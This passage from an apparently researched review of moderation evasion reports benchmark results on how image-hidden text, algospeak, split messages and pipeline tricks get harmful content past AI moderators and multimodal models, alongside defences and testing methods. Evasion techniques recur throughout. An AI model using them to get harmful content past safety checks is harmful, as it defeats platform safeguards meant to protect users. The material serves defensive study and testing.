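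Each model had to transcribe the text in an image and then call the image safe or unsafe. The researchers report the attack success rate, counting all the images, and a second measure:

text extraction rate = images whose hidden text appears in the model's reply / all images

| How the text is hidden | GPT-5: passed | GPT-5: extracted | Gemini 2.5 Pro: passed | Gemini 2.5 Pro: extracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
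| Tiny | 98.0% | 18.2% | 80.0% | 40.2% |
| Partly covered | 98.9% | 9.7% | 82.9% | 22.7% |
| Faint | 99.5% | 4.0% | 96.0% | 5.5% |
| Messy handwriting | 95.4% | 15.8% | 60.8% | 44.4% |
| Distorted or decorative letters | 100.0% | 11.1% | 91.0% | 21.1% |
| Formed by a generated scene | 99.5% | 0.3% | 98.8% | 1.8% |
| Buried in other text | 98.0% | 42.3% | 84.0% | 62.6% |
| Disguised as an everyday object | 99.0% | 58.0% | 87.0% | 72.0% |
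| Split up as a puzzle | 99.0% | 35.0% | 80.0% | 58.0% |
| Average | 98.6% | 21.6% | 84.5% | 36.5% |

The averages give each technique equal weight, although generated scenes make up 400 of the images. Counted by image, Gemini passed about 86%.

Four Qwen models passed between 88% and 92% on average. The largest, with 235 billion parameters, passed 90.4%, hardly better than the smallest, with 8 billion, which passed 91.9%.

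### Sight or judgement?

When a generated scene forms the text, the extraction rate is close to zero. The models fail to detect the text, and a model that detects only a forest has no basis for classifying the picture as unsafe.

The last three techniques in the table leave the characters readable but disguise the message, for example by spelling it with the first letters of a poem's lines. GPT-5 extracted the text from 45.1% of these images on average but called only 1.3% unsafe. It therefore passed at least 43.8% of the images despite extracting their text, and Gemini did so for at least 47.9%. These look like failures of judgement, which better text extraction wouldn't prevent.

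However, the figures for judgement are less reliable than those for sight. By the paper's definition, extraction succeeds if every character of the hidden text occurs somewhere in the reply. The words "printed fruit" contain all the letters of "turnip", so a long reply could count as a success by chance, and pictures full of text tend to produce long replies. A model that copies out a whole poem would also count as successful, even if it didn't pick out the message in the poem's first letters.

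With the other six techniques, GPT-5 also passed most of the text it extracted. It may have applied a lenient standard or considered some of the messages harmless. Testing the same messages in plain type would help separate these explanations from the effect of hiding the text, but the main results don't include that test.

### Hateful messages in generated scenes

Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Hate in Plain Sight*, did make that comparison. They used an image generator to embed each of 62 hateful messages (23 slurs and 39 pictures of symbols) in 30 harmless scenes. Three annotators judged that 1,571 of the 1,860 images contained the complete message. They noticed it immediately in 1,031 of these, but had to blur or shrink the other 540 to see it.

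The researchers tested six moderation classifiers and nine multimodal models. The table shows how often five of these flagged the messages. Q16 is an open classifier for unsafe images.

| Moderator | Plain slurs | Hidden slurs | Plain symbols | Hidden symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 2.3% | 100% | 3.2% |
| Gemini 2 | 87.0% | 3.0% | 89.7% | 4.3% |
| Q16 | 69.6% | 20.9% | 84.6% | 24.5% |
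| Microsoft's multimodal service | 21.7% | 0.2% | 43.6% | 0.2% |
| OpenAI's omni-moderation | 4.3% | 0.8% | 2.6% | 1.0% |

GPT-4o's result is the clearest, because the model recognised every plain message as hateful but missed nearly all of the hidden ones. OpenAI's moderation service doesn't check pictures for hate, so its low scores on the hidden messages are weak evidence of the effect of hiding them.

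The difference remains even for pictures in which the annotators noticed the message immediately. GPT-4o flagged only 5.3% of those with slurs and 4.0% of those with symbols. Asking the models to ignore fine detail and look for larger patterns step by step didn't help much, and it made GPT-4o slightly worse. The best result with this method was about 10%, from an open model.

Qu and colleagues also hid single digits in 260 scenes and asked the models what each image showed. The best model, Gemini 2, identified 9.5% of the digits. Identifying a digit requires no judgement about hate, so the models failed because they did not detect the hidden shapes.

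The researchers traced the problem to CLIP, an image encoder that many open models use. CLIP learned from pictures paired with captions, which usually describe the objects in a scene rather than a larger shape the objects form. CLIP gave similar lists of numbers to pictures made from the same scene description, whatever message they contained.

### Does training teach a model to read, or only to suspect?

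The SmuggleBench researchers tried two defences. The first was a prompt that led the largest Qwen model through a careful inspection of each picture. It lowered the average attack success rate from 90.4% to 83.2%, but raised the false positive rate on 1,700 safe images from 1.5% to 4.2%. The attack success rate for text in generated scenes stayed at 99.0%, because more careful reasoning doesn't help when the model doesn't perceive the letters. *ArmorOCR* (2026) also objects that such prompts have to be adapted to each benchmark.

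The second defence was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new examples. The researchers fine-tuned a smaller Qwen model on half of the attack images and half of the safe ones, then tested it on the rest.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate, all techniques | 95.0% | 13.5% |
| Text extraction rate, all techniques | 24.8% | 34.9% |
| False positive rate | 1.6% | 8.2% |
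| Attack success rate, faint text | 99.0% | 24.5% |
| Text extraction rate, faint text | 3.1% | 4.6% |

The results for faint text suggest that the drop to 13.5% is not a solution. After training, the model flagged 75.5% of these images but extracted the text from only 4.6%, so it flagged at least 70.9% without fully reading the message. The researchers infer that it mostly learned the style of the attack images.

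The findings of Peng and colleagues make it plausible that a model can learn to flag hidden text without reading it, if its encoder retains the presence of the text much better than its content. Training would have rewarded this, because the attack images all contained disguised harmful text and the safe images were ordinary pictures from the web. Alternatively, the model may have read enough of a message to judge it but missed a character or two, which counts as a failed extraction.

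Showing the model harmless messages in the same styles, such as a birthday greeting in faint letters, could test whether it has learned only the style. If it has, it would flag them too. The false positive rate of 8.2% doesn't settle this because it was measured on ordinary pictures. That rate is already high for a platform, at 82,000 wrong flags per million harmless images, compared with 16,000 before training.

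Qu and colleagues used a better comparison when they trained a classifier on their own pictures. Their harmless examples were also optical illusions, but with digits, apples and chairs hidden in them, so the classifier couldn't separate the two groups by style alone. It got 93.8% of the test pictures right. But the researchers had only 62 hateful messages, each hidden in up to 30 scenes, so many of the test pictures may have contained messages that were also in the training pictures.

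### Are the models of late 2026 better?

Newer versions have replaced GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of either study on the models of late 2026. The closest evidence comes from Peng and colleagues (October 2026), who collected 1,076 images, mostly profile photos, from a working moderation system. People had hidden web addresses, contact details and slogans in the broad shapes of the images.

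The researchers measured how well models transcribed all the text in each picture. A perfect transcription scores 100, reading "turnip" as "tumip" would score 67, and a transcription that is more than half wrong scores 0.

| Reader | Original picture | Picture shrunk to 40 by 40 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| People | 98.6 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.3 | 11.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18.2 | 44.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.3 | 6.3 |
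| Qwen3.5-9B | 26.5 | 68.6 |

The researchers collected pictures that had defeated a moderation model, so these figures don't show how often current models miss text in general. Nearly all the pictures also mix Chinese characters with Latin letters, which affects the ranking. Claude scored 33.5 on the Latin letters and 14.3 on the Chinese characters. The test measures only reading, so a model might have flagged some pictures it couldn't read.

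*Sorry Robot, Happy Human* (İncidelen, Kashkash and colleagues, 2026) tested six other recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on 300 pictures in which softly shaded letters lie beneath sharply outlined ones that spell something else. Ten people read the shaded text correctly in 96.3% of the pictures. No model read it correctly in more than 1%, even when the instructions explained the two layers and told it to ignore the outlines. The text was harmless English, so neither difficulty with Chinese characters nor avoidance of offensive words can explain the failures.

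So the weakness persisted in models released well after GPT-5, at least for text that people read from broad shapes. There is less recent evidence about judgement. A late-2026 model may be much better at recognising a threat in a poem, but these reading tests don't measure that.

### Giving the model another view

When İncidelen and colleagues shrank the same pictures to 64 by 64 pixels, the outlines disappeared and the models read the shaded text in 94% to 100% of them. *SemVink* (2025) reports a similar jump for generated scenes, from at most 5% to at least 91%. Shrinking can erase small text and reveal large text, so a moderator would need to check both the full picture and a shrunken copy.

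Shrinking was much less reliable on the pictures from the working moderation system. It helped Gemini but made Claude and GPT-6 Astra worse. One reason may be that the score covers all the text in a picture, including small print that shrinking makes unreadable.

Other transformations have similar limits. Blurring pictures and then increasing the contrast raised GPT-4o's detection rate for Qu and colleagues' hateful scenes from 3% to 70%, but no single filter works best for every picture, and filters can also cause false alarms. *VACoT* (2025) therefore trains a model to choose transformations while it answers.

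In *Now You See the Hate*, Chen and Soydaner (2026) make seven versions of each picture, including a blurred one, one with stronger contrast and one that shows only edges. Their software compares these with the same seven versions of known hateful messages and learns which versions to rely on for each picture. On Qu and colleagues' collection, it detected 95.9% of the hateful pictures and passed 90.6% of the harmless ones, which contained hidden digits. The software depends on a library of known messages, however, and does worse on unfamiliar kinds of symbols.

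Peng and colleagues instead trained a model to read the original picture without a second view. During training, a fixed copy of the model received the picture, a shrunken version and the correct transcription. The model being trained received only the original picture and learned to match the copy's probabilities for each possible next piece of text. This raised Qwen3.5-9B's score from 26.5 to 88.6.

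Since the score measures transcription, the model can't have improved merely by recognising the style of the pictures. Most of the improvement came from training the image encoder. Training only that part brought the score to 71.1, while training only the language part brought it to 29.3. The full training slightly reduced the model's ability to read ordinary text, and its score on a document question-answering test fell from 95.9 to 93.0. It also gave no clear benefit on pictures in which the generator had largely destroyed the strokes of the letters.

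## Which methods do people use on real platforms?

Researchers have to examine real posts to find out which evasion methods people use, because a laboratory test can show that an attack works but not that anyone uses it. They usually don't know what the posters intended or whether a moderator ever checked the posts.

### Memes on Instagram

Before their captcha experiments, Conti and colleagues reviewed memes and adult humour on Instagram, covering the latest 100 posts on each of six pages (three English and three Italian) and the latest 1,000 English posts under each of four hashtags. They sorted what they found into nine techniques by the part of a moderation system each would probably defeat. The table gives each technique's lowest and highest share among the ten sources.

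| Technique | Part likely to fail | Share of posts |
|---|---|---|
| Text on a busy background | OCR | 14–77% |
| Emoji in place of words | OCR | 0–23% |
| Objects covering part of the text | OCR | 0–11% |
| Distorted text | OCR | 0–10% |
| Text within the scene, such as on a sign | OCR | 0.8–9% |
| Objects shaped like letters | OCR | 0–0.4% |
| Slang | Classifier | 1–26% |
| Digits or symbols in place of letters | Classifier | 0–15% |
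| Typos | Classifier | 0–5.9% |

The 77% comes from a single Italian page. Under the four hashtags, between 18% and 32% of posts had text on a busy background.

The researchers counted every post that might confuse a moderator, including harmless ones, so these figures don't measure intent. A joke written across a holiday photo, for example, has a busy background. Emoji, symbols, typos and covered letters are more suggestive of intent, because people used them mainly on swear words and sexual content. But newspapers put asterisks in swear words long before automated moderation, to avoid offending readers.

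The survey also can't show which techniques work, because it missed any posts that Instagram had already removed, and many of the posts still online may not have broken a rule.

### Adverts for illicit services

The intent is clearer in pornographic adverts on platforms that ban pornography. For *Stealthy Porn* (2019), Yuan, Tang and colleagues searched for altered images of this kind on the Chinese forum site Baidu Tieba and the Chinese microblogging site Sina Weibo. In 2018 they downloaded about 4 million images from active forums and the comments on popular accounts.

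Their software kept images that contained text or a QR code, since an advert has to tell customers where to go. It then found each person and checked that area separately for explicit content, because an advertiser can't obscure everything without losing customers' interest, so some part of the picture is usually still clear. The researchers counted an image only if their software flagged it and at least one of four existing detectors missed it. They found 4,353, or about one in every 930 images.

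| Alteration | Share of the 4,353 images |
|---|---|
| Noise | 48.9% |
| Covering part of the picture | 34.8% |
| Rotation | 24.9% |
| Blur | 19.0% |
| Changed colours | 3.7% |
| Added texture, such as a brick pattern | 3.0% |
| Transparency or an overlaid picture | 1.0% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because advertisers combined techniques, and 816 images had at least three. People could easily see most of the changes, but that matters little to advertisers, who only need customers to recognise the subject.

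The four detectors, from Google, Baidu, Yahoo and Clarifai, each caught between 28.5% and 39.7% of the 4,353 images, and 35.6% got past all four. These rates understate how well the detectors worked, because the researchers had left out every image that all four caught. If they left out 4,000 images, a detector that caught 30% of the remaining 4,353 would have caught about 64% of the full set.

Some of the adverts used pipeline attacks. One image showed different content on a white background and on a black one, years before Xia and Chen tested transparent pixels systematically. Animated images were very common, and some moderators check only the first frame. A popular free scanner failed to read 595 of the 1,430 QR codes, so a moderator using it would have missed them. Those codes still opened in WeChat, the messaging app that many customers used.

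The advertisers also relied on repetition. The largest campaign used 1,314 accounts to post 1,325 images, of which 1,238 were altered versions of the same picture. Many of the accounts in the study had been hijacked from ordinary users, so losing one did the advertiser little harm. By the end of August 2018, Baidu had banned or deleted 2,748 of the 3,080 Tieba accounts involved, but 399 of the 472 Weibo accounts were still active.

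These results may not apply elsewhere. In a small search of Twitter, Yuan and colleagues found only six such images among 80,000. They suggest that China's strict ban on pornography gives advertisers there more reason to disguise it.

"Nudify" apps make fake nude pictures of real people. Some of their advertisers use harmless pictures to avoid nudity detection and set up new web addresses when the old ones stop working, according to Meta's *Taking Action Against 'Nudify' Apps* (2025). Meta sued the company behind one group of these apps, CrushAI. A reporter for the news outlet Indicator had watched CrushAI get past Meta's checks for a year with dozens of web domains, hundreds of advertiser accounts and thousands of adverts. The nudity detector classified the harmless pictures correctly, since they show no nudity, but the adverts still break the rules because of the app they promote.

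### QAnon and Facebook's meme reader

In 2018 Facebook published details of Rosetta, a system that extracts text from pictures and passes it to a classifier. The company ran it on a billion public images and videos a day to look for hate speech and known hoaxes, among other things. "Q", the anonymous figure whose posts inspired the QAnon conspiracy theory, then linked to news articles about the system. Followers responded by making memes with obscured fonts, crooked lettering and backwards writing, according to WIRED's *QAnon Is Trying to Trick Facebook's Meme-Reading AI*.

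The memes were clearly meant to evade moderation, but it isn't known whether they did. WIRED reported that it wasn't clear whether the tricks would work or how seriously anyone had tested them. Many of the memes first turned up on another site, 8chan. Facebook didn't restrict QAnon groups until August 2020, so an undisguised meme would probably have stayed up in 2018 unless it broke some other rule. Even if a disguised one stayed up, that would be little evidence that the disguise worked.

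When the restrictions came, QAnon followers turned to simpler changes. Page administrators almost immediately began replacing "Q" with "Cue", as The Markup (2020) reports in an article about a QAnon advert that got through Facebook's filters. Others used "17", because Q is the 17th letter of the alphabet, or posted memes without captions and screenshots from pages that Facebook had removed. First Draft's *How QAnon content endures on social media through visuals and code words* describes these methods and notes that Facebook had released no details of how well its moderation worked on pictures. So when a meme stayed up, outsiders couldn't tell whether the OCR had failed, the classifier had misjudged the text or Facebook hadn't checked the picture at all.

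### Coded words and the reasons for them

Replacing "Q" with "Cue" is an example of algospeak, wording chosen so that people will understand it but automated moderation won't detect it. Other common examples are "unalive" for "kill" or "die" and "seggs" for "sex". The words reach the classifier unchanged, so algospeak is a model attack if the message breaks a rule, though often it doesn't.

Some groups use codes to spread content that a platform forbids. A Facebook group with a couple of hundred thousand members, who blamed Covid vaccines for deaths, used a carrot emoji in place of the word "vaccine". The group was unusually open about its reason. Fortune (2022) reported that its description said "carrots are to date not picked up by the AI censors".

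Other people fear that a moderator will wrongly remove a harmless post. *Experiences of Censorship on TikTok Across Marginalised Identities* (2024) describes users who worry about words such as "lesbian" and write "le$bean" instead. Klug, Steen and Yurechko (2023), in *How Algorithm Awareness Impacts Algospeak Use on TikTok*, interviewed creators who used such spellings, a form of algospeak, to avoid unjust penalties. They found that algospeak helped creators avoid these penalties but often made it harder to produce good content.

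A code can also mark who belongs to a group. According to VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025), far-right accounts on TikTok use emoji, numbers and symbols both to evade moderation and to strengthen their sense of shared identity. Some marginalised users spell words so that only certain readers will understand them, which may protect these users from harassment.

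State censorship is another reason people disguise what they post. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found that changing a picture's colours or orientation could stop WeChat's filter from detecting the text in it. A dissident and a seller of illegal goods could use the same change. *Beyond Surface Forms* (2026), which studies coded language on TikTok and Bluesky, therefore warns that using coded language isn't in itself evidence of harmful intent.

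### Do the codes work?

Many people use algospeak without knowing whether they need it. In the BBC's *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025), YouTube, Meta and TikTok all deny suppressing posts for particular words. In August 2025, people posting videos of protests against US immigration raids called them a "music festival" so that the platforms wouldn't hide them. The linguist Adam Aleksic, whose video on the subject the BBC quotes, found no evidence that the platforms were suppressing news of the protests. The coded videos became more popular than ordinary ones because viewers enjoyed being in on the joke, and that popularity convinced people that the censorship was real.

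Dash (2026), in *We are going to kill "unalive"*, suggests that people may avoid ordinary words about death only because nobody is willing to test what happens if they use them. "Unalive" is now so well known that a platform that wanted to hide posts about death could easily look for it too.

The fear has some basis, though. Meta openly reduced the reach of political content between 2023 and 2025, and documents leaked in 2019 showed that TikTok had told moderators to suppress posts by disabled, poor and LGBTQ+ users. TikTok said this was a blunt measure against bullying that it had since dropped.

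Openly hateful posts can also stay up. *Malicious earworms and useful memes* (2025), a study of far-right content set to popular sounds on TikTok, found that very little of it disappeared, even when the words or audio were explicitly hateful. If a coded post stays up on such a platform, the code may not be the reason.

One drawback of codes is that people may not understand them. After TikTok removed several of his videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, the comedian Alex Pearlman began calling Epstein "the Island Man". He told the BBC that much of his audience wouldn't know whom he meant.

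Fillies, Robertson and Hancock (2026), in *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*, measured this trade-off with language models. They took 20 false claims about Covid and disguised up to five words in each, using seven methods. They then asked seven models to identify the misinformation and, in a separate test, to recover the original words.

The conflict is clearest in the results for GPT-4o-mini, a small, older model. On average, it took 2.7 code words per claim to get half of the claims past the model. But when a claim contained one code word, the model recovered the original only 40% of the time. By contrast, the model could still work out most misspelled words, but it also flagged more than 80% of the claims with five misspellings.

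No people took part, and a model's guesses are a poor substitute for readers who already share a code. Members of the carrot group already knew what the emoji meant, but an outsider would have had to guess, which limits how far such a message can spread.

### Learning from a visible filter

It's easier to recognise deliberate evasion when people can see what a filter has blocked. Roblox, a gaming platform popular with children, replaces blocked words in its chat with hash marks. In *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox*, Kaushik, Hasan and colleagues (2026) examined what players typed after their words were blocked.

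Roblox offers no way to download chats, so the researchers recorded the screen in four public games during 2024 and 2025 and read the text with OCR. They collected about 2 million messages, about 4% of which contained hash marks. They then read 12,612 messages from 94 users whom the filter had repeatedly blocked.

Players got around the filter by splitting a message over several lines, replacing a letter with a digit, using an abbreviation or describing the hidden word. Splitting was the most common method among the cases the researchers reviewed. If the filter hides "useless" in the insult "you useless turnip", for example, a player might type "use" and "less" in separate messages. The filter seems to check each message separately, which would make this a pipeline attack, because even a perfect classifier would not flag "less" on its own.

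The hash marks give players the same information that an attacker gets from a black-box test. One player tried several ways of naming a blocked app and complained about the filter between attempts. A blocked message followed by a reworded one is much better evidence of intent than an odd spelling alone.

The study can't show how common each method is among players or how often it succeeds. Kaushik and colleagues chose users whom the filter had often blocked, and stopped reading when further users added no new methods. Some odd spellings may also be OCR errors, since one transcript has "mv name" for "my name". The software also deleted messages more than 85% alike as duplicates, and may have deleted some slightly altered second attempts.

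### Cheap edits or calculated changes?

None of these methods requires a substitute model or any mathematics. Making the web images in SmuggleBench, with their tiny, covered or handwritten text, also took no knowledge of a particular classifier. Simple edits are good enough for someone who has many accounts and an audience that doesn't mind a grainy picture. Calculating a faint pattern makes more sense when the picture has to look untouched or when each failed attempt has serious consequences.

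Yuan and colleagues looked for calculated changes by searching their collection for clear pictures with barely visible alterations that had got past all four detectors. They found none. To test their software, they made 200 pictures with such alterations to fool Yahoo's detector, and the software caught 196 of them.

But the search could have missed pictures made to fool a single detector. An advertiser on Tieba only had to fool Baidu's, and a change calculated for that detector might not have worked on Google's or Yahoo's. The evidence is also from 2018. Public models have since made calculated changes easier to produce, and a language model can now reword a post over many rounds, as in *EvoHarmBench*. Either method could be in use without outsiders noticing, since a faint pattern is hard to see and a well-reworded post looks like any other.

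### What only the platform can check

Outsiders mostly see the posts that stayed up. If 100 disguised insults are online, the platform may have removed 10 others or 10,000. The disguise worked 91% of the time in the first case and 1% in the second, but outsiders see the same 100 posts in both.

Outsiders also cannot tell whether a post got through because of preprocessing, the classifier or a human reviewer. To find out, a researcher would need the classifier's input, its score and the record of the decision, which platforms rarely share.

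*X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in August 2026, X published code that lets users check their posts for restrictions. Users could compare a post that says "dead" with an otherwise identical one that says "unalive". Many such comparisons could show whether the substitution affects restrictions on X, but not how often people use it to hide content that breaks the rules.

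## What can defenders change, and what does it cost?

Unlike an outsider, a platform can look up what happened to a post that got through. If the classifier never received the forbidden content, the platform has to repair the pipeline. If the classifier received the content and passed it, the platform has to improve the classifier or have people check more of its decisions.

### One copy for people and software

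The most thorough pipeline repair is to convert each upload to a plain standard copy and use that copy for both viewers and the classifier. Suppose someone uploads an HDR file that shows a loaf of bread on ordinary screens and a knife on HDR screens. If the platform keeps only the ordinary version, the classifier correctly passes a picture of bread, and the knife is never published.

The conversion also stops tricks that nobody has described yet, if they depend on data it discards. Retraining the classifier can't do this, because the classifier received an ordinary picture of bread. If it learned to flag that picture, it would also flag harmless photos from bakeries.

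By contrast, the standard copy of a knife photo with a calculated pattern still contains the knife and most of the pattern. In *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested how well patterns that make harmless pictures look forbidden survive processing. The patterns worked 78.4% of the time on unprocessed pictures, 71.2% after JPEG compression and 61.4% after the most effective kind of blurring. An attacker who allowed for these steps might do better.

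A platform can also add checks for content that no component examines. The table compares the three repairs.

| What the attacker uploads | One standard copy | An added check | A retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| A knife visible only on HDR screens | Removes the knife | Finds it, if the check covers both versions | No effect |
| A typed threat in a picture, on a site without OCR | No effect | Finds it, if the OCR can read it | No effect |
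| A knife photo with a calculated pattern | Little effect | No effect | May recognise the knife |

Converting uploads to a standard copy removes some features, such as HDR highlights and transparent stickers. The copy also has to reach the classifier intact, because fine details can disappear if the software shrinks it again. Added checks take computing power, and their mistakes accumulate. If five checks each wrongly flag 1% of harmless posts, independently of one another, together they flag 4.9%.

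Tests of commercial text moderators show the same division between repairs. In *MTTM*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) altered abusive messages that each service had flagged. The table shows the share that then passed.

| Alteration | Google (Perspective) | Baidu | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symbols inserted in words | 57.1% | 0.0% | 2.2% |
| Words replaced by sound-alikes | 73.4% | 26.8% | 77.4% |

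The researchers attribute the low figures to software that cleans the text before it reaches the classifier. A Baidu patent describes removing unusual characters and converting decorative letters to normal ones. Cleaning can delete a stray symbol, but it leaves a sound-alike in place because it is an ordinary word, so the classifier has to infer the intended meaning.

### Training on altered examples

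Adversarial training adds altered examples, with their correct labels, to a classifier's training data. It works best when the defender can predict the attack. In *DUMB and DUMBer*, Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when the defender can't. They extended the 2023 experiment by Alecci and colleagues, whose tasks included telling cats from dogs, by also varying the training method. This gave 240 versions of the classifier for each of the three tasks. Altered pictures made up 20% of the training data for the adversarially trained versions.

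The researchers measured how much of an attack's success the training removed:

attack mitigation rate = (success before training − success after) / success before training

If the success rate falls from 50% to 10%, the mitigation rate is 80%. If the success rate rises from 4% to 6%, the mitigation rate is −50%, which means the training made the classifier more vulnerable.

The best method keeps generating altered pictures during training that target the classifier's current weaknesses. It cut the success rate of strong attacks by up to 97% on the easiest task, telling bicycles from motorbikes. But 20.5% of all assessments had a negative mitigation rate, meaning the defense made the attack more successful. Most of these involved attacks that had succeeded less than a fifth of the time before the defense, so the damage was often small in absolute terms.

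Training backfired mainly when the attacker's substitute model and the target had different architectures. These pairs make up two thirds of the possible combinations but accounted for 81% of the failures. If the assessments were spread evenly over the combinations, training backfired in about 25% of cases with different architectures and 11% of cases with the same one. Using pictures from a different search engine had almost no effect on these failures, but it made training less beneficial for the hardest task, telling men from women.

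Bing's cat pictures probably look much like Google's. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* used a harder test, with fake faces from a collection the detectors hadn't been trained on. The table shows how often the detectors misclassified attacked pictures.

| Training | Familiar collection, same architecture | Familiar collection, different architecture | New collection, same architecture | New collection, different architecture |
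|---|---|---|---|---|
| No altered pictures | 85.7% | 68.7% | 53.0% | 55.8% |
| One strong attack | 20.2% | 34.2% | 58.4% | 59.9% |
| Three attacks, calculated on several models | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.3% | 57.0% |

The most varied training stopped almost all the attacks on familiar material, even when the attacker used a different architecture, but it gave no protection on the new collection. Some of the errors on the new collection aren't due to the attacks, because the detectors were already much less accurate there and the study counts every attacked picture that a detector gets wrong. Still, platforms receive new kinds of pictures all the time, so these results are probably the better guide to what they can expect.

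In Marchiori and colleagues' tests, most adversarial training methods didn't change the classifiers' accuracy on unaltered pictures. The exception, which combined two attacks, lowered the average F1 by about 4%. With that method, one classifier's F1 for telling men from women fell from 0.925 to 0.831.

Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that robust models are expensive and less accurate, and that most real-world applications may not need them if other design choices can remove the risk. Giving people and software the same standard copy of the content is one such choice. But moderation still seems to need robust models, because many people have a reason to attack it and no change to the pipeline will catch a reworded threat.

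### Tests that compare two verdicts

To test a moderator in the usual way, someone has to decide the correct verdict for every test item. Metamorphic testing avoids most of this work by altering an item in a way that shouldn't matter and checking whether the verdict changes. If a service flags "you useless turnip", it should also flag "you usleess turnip". With T for an alteration that leaves the meaning clear to people, the requirement is

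f(m(T(x))) = f(m(x))

The test covers preprocessing as well as the classifier, because it needs only the service's answers.

For *MTTM*, Wang and colleagues looked through 2,000 real messages and found 121 toxic ones that people seemed to have altered to evade moderation. They turned the methods people had used into 11 automatic alterations. Much of the same team did this for text in images in *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023), deriving 21 alterations from the 240 images in a set of 5,000 that were toxic and deliberately altered. Scribbling over the text was the most common, at 46% of the 240.

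The five commercial services tested caught an average of 97.8% of 150 harmful pictures collected from the internet. The table shows how often abusive text passed after some of the alterations.

| Alteration | Google | Microsoft | Alibaba | Baidu | Tencent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scribbling | 6% | 18% | 34% | 34% | 12% |
| Rotated picture | 0% | 2% | 16% | 100% | 18% |
| Lines through the text | 78% | 50% | 92% | 0% | 100% |
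| Letters split between frames of an animation | 96% | 96% | 56% | 66% | 40% |
| Mirrored picture | 100% | 86% | 98% | 100% | 100% |

A single average would hide these differences. Baidu's service failed on every rotated picture but read every text with lines through it, so Baidu might only need to straighten pictures before reading them. The figures for mirrored text exaggerate the problem because people also find it hard to read and may have to flip it back, as the researchers acknowledge.

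The low error rates for Google and Microsoft are hard to reconcile with the captcha study by Conti and colleagues, in which both companies' image services let through nearly all plainly typed offensive words. The two teams may have set up the services differently.

Both metamorphic studies also used their failed test cases as training data. After training on 300 altered messages, an open text classifier missed at most 5.9% of each kind of alteration, compared with up to 76.2% before. Its accuracy on ordinary messages hardly changed. For pictures, 4% to 36% of the altered items still passed after the researchers retrained both the OCR and the text classifier.

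However, the added examples were all toxic, so the classifier could have simply learned to treat altered text as suspicious, as the model fine-tuned on SmuggleBench apparently did. A tester can check for this with altered harmless posts. For example, "you lovley turnip" should pass if "you lovely turnip" does.

The results after retraining also exclude the animations. An automated moderator that reads only one frame receives only some of the letters, and training can't restore the rest.

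A newer version, *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), tests audio moderators with 14 alterations, including echo, pitch changes and sound-alike words. The most effective alteration for each of five commercial services got between 16.7% and 51.1% of the toxic clips through. Most audio moderators appear to turn speech into text before judging it, so speech recognition can fail in the same way as OCR.

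Metamorphic tests are fast enough to repeat after every software update. The text version needs one query per altered message, while two attacks that search for weak points took 73 and 605 times as long. But a fixed list of alterations can't replace a test like *EvoHarmBench*, which rewrites posts after each verdict. Jian and colleagues plan to release its data and code so that others can run it.

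### How many false alarms can reviewers handle?

Suppose a platform receives one million pictures a day, of which 1,000 are evasive. A detector catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 9% of the rest, the higher of the two rates reported for the outlier detector that looked for captcha-style text:

true alerts = 1,000 × 0.80 = 800

false alerts = 999,000 × 0.09 = 89,910

Fewer than one alert in 100 is correct. If each reviewer checks 50 pictures an hour for eight hours, the platform needs 227 reviewers to find 800 pictures. The table shows how this changes with the false positive rate, assuming the detector still catches 80%.

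| False positive rate | False alerts a day | Alerts that are correct | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 89,910 | 0.9% | 227 |
| 1% | 9,990 | 7.4% | 27 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 44% | 5 |
| 0.01% | 100 | 89% | 3 |

A platform can also start from the number of pictures its reviewers can check:

highest workable false positive rate = (daily review capacity − true alerts) / harmless pictures

Five reviewers can check 2,000 pictures a day, so the limit is (2,000 − 800) / 999,000, or about 0.12%. If two people have to check each picture, the reviewers can check only 1,000 a day, and the limit falls to 0.02%.

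The table's figures are optimistic because a stricter flagging threshold usually catches fewer evasive pictures too. Moderation models differ greatly in how much detection they lose. *Iris Content Guard* (2026) compares models that screen requests to AI systems, with each model's threshold set to flag at most 5% of safe items. The best model caught 78.6% of harmful requests, while a DeepSeek model with nearly the same F1 (88.5%, compared with 88.8%) caught only 46.6%. F1 alone is therefore a poor basis for choosing a detector when review time is limited. Even a 5% false-positive rate is about 40 times what the five reviewers could handle.

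General-purpose models can flag far more posts than people do. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), people flagged 2.4% of a random set of posts. Several models flagged 21% to 28% of the same posts when given one type of example with the policy, and 33% to 55% when given another. Gemini 3.5 stayed below 6%.

Showing that a false positive rate is low enough also takes a large test. *SITO* (2026) tested a commercial text service and found no false positives in three categories, each with 115 to 118 harmless cases. But with so few cases, the true rate could still be as high as 3.2%. At that rate, only one flag in five would be correct under the study's assumptions. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,700 harmless cases with no false positives.

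Defenders can reduce the number of alerts by running a slower, more accurate check on the pictures that the detector flags. If this check keeps 90% of the evasive pictures and 1% of the harmless ones, it leaves 720 true alerts and 899 false ones, which five reviewers could handle. The reduction may be smaller in practice, because the detector and the second check may wrongly flag the same unusual photos. Some alerts, such as those for mismatched HDR files, don't need a reviewer.

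A platform can also rank posts and send reviewers as many as they have time for. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) simulates this by ranking tweets on both their hate score and how much attention they receive, so that reviewers get to the most widely seen hate sooner. Ranking doesn't remove false positives. Among the 0.5% of tweets with the highest hate scores, an average of 38% were offensive but not hateful.

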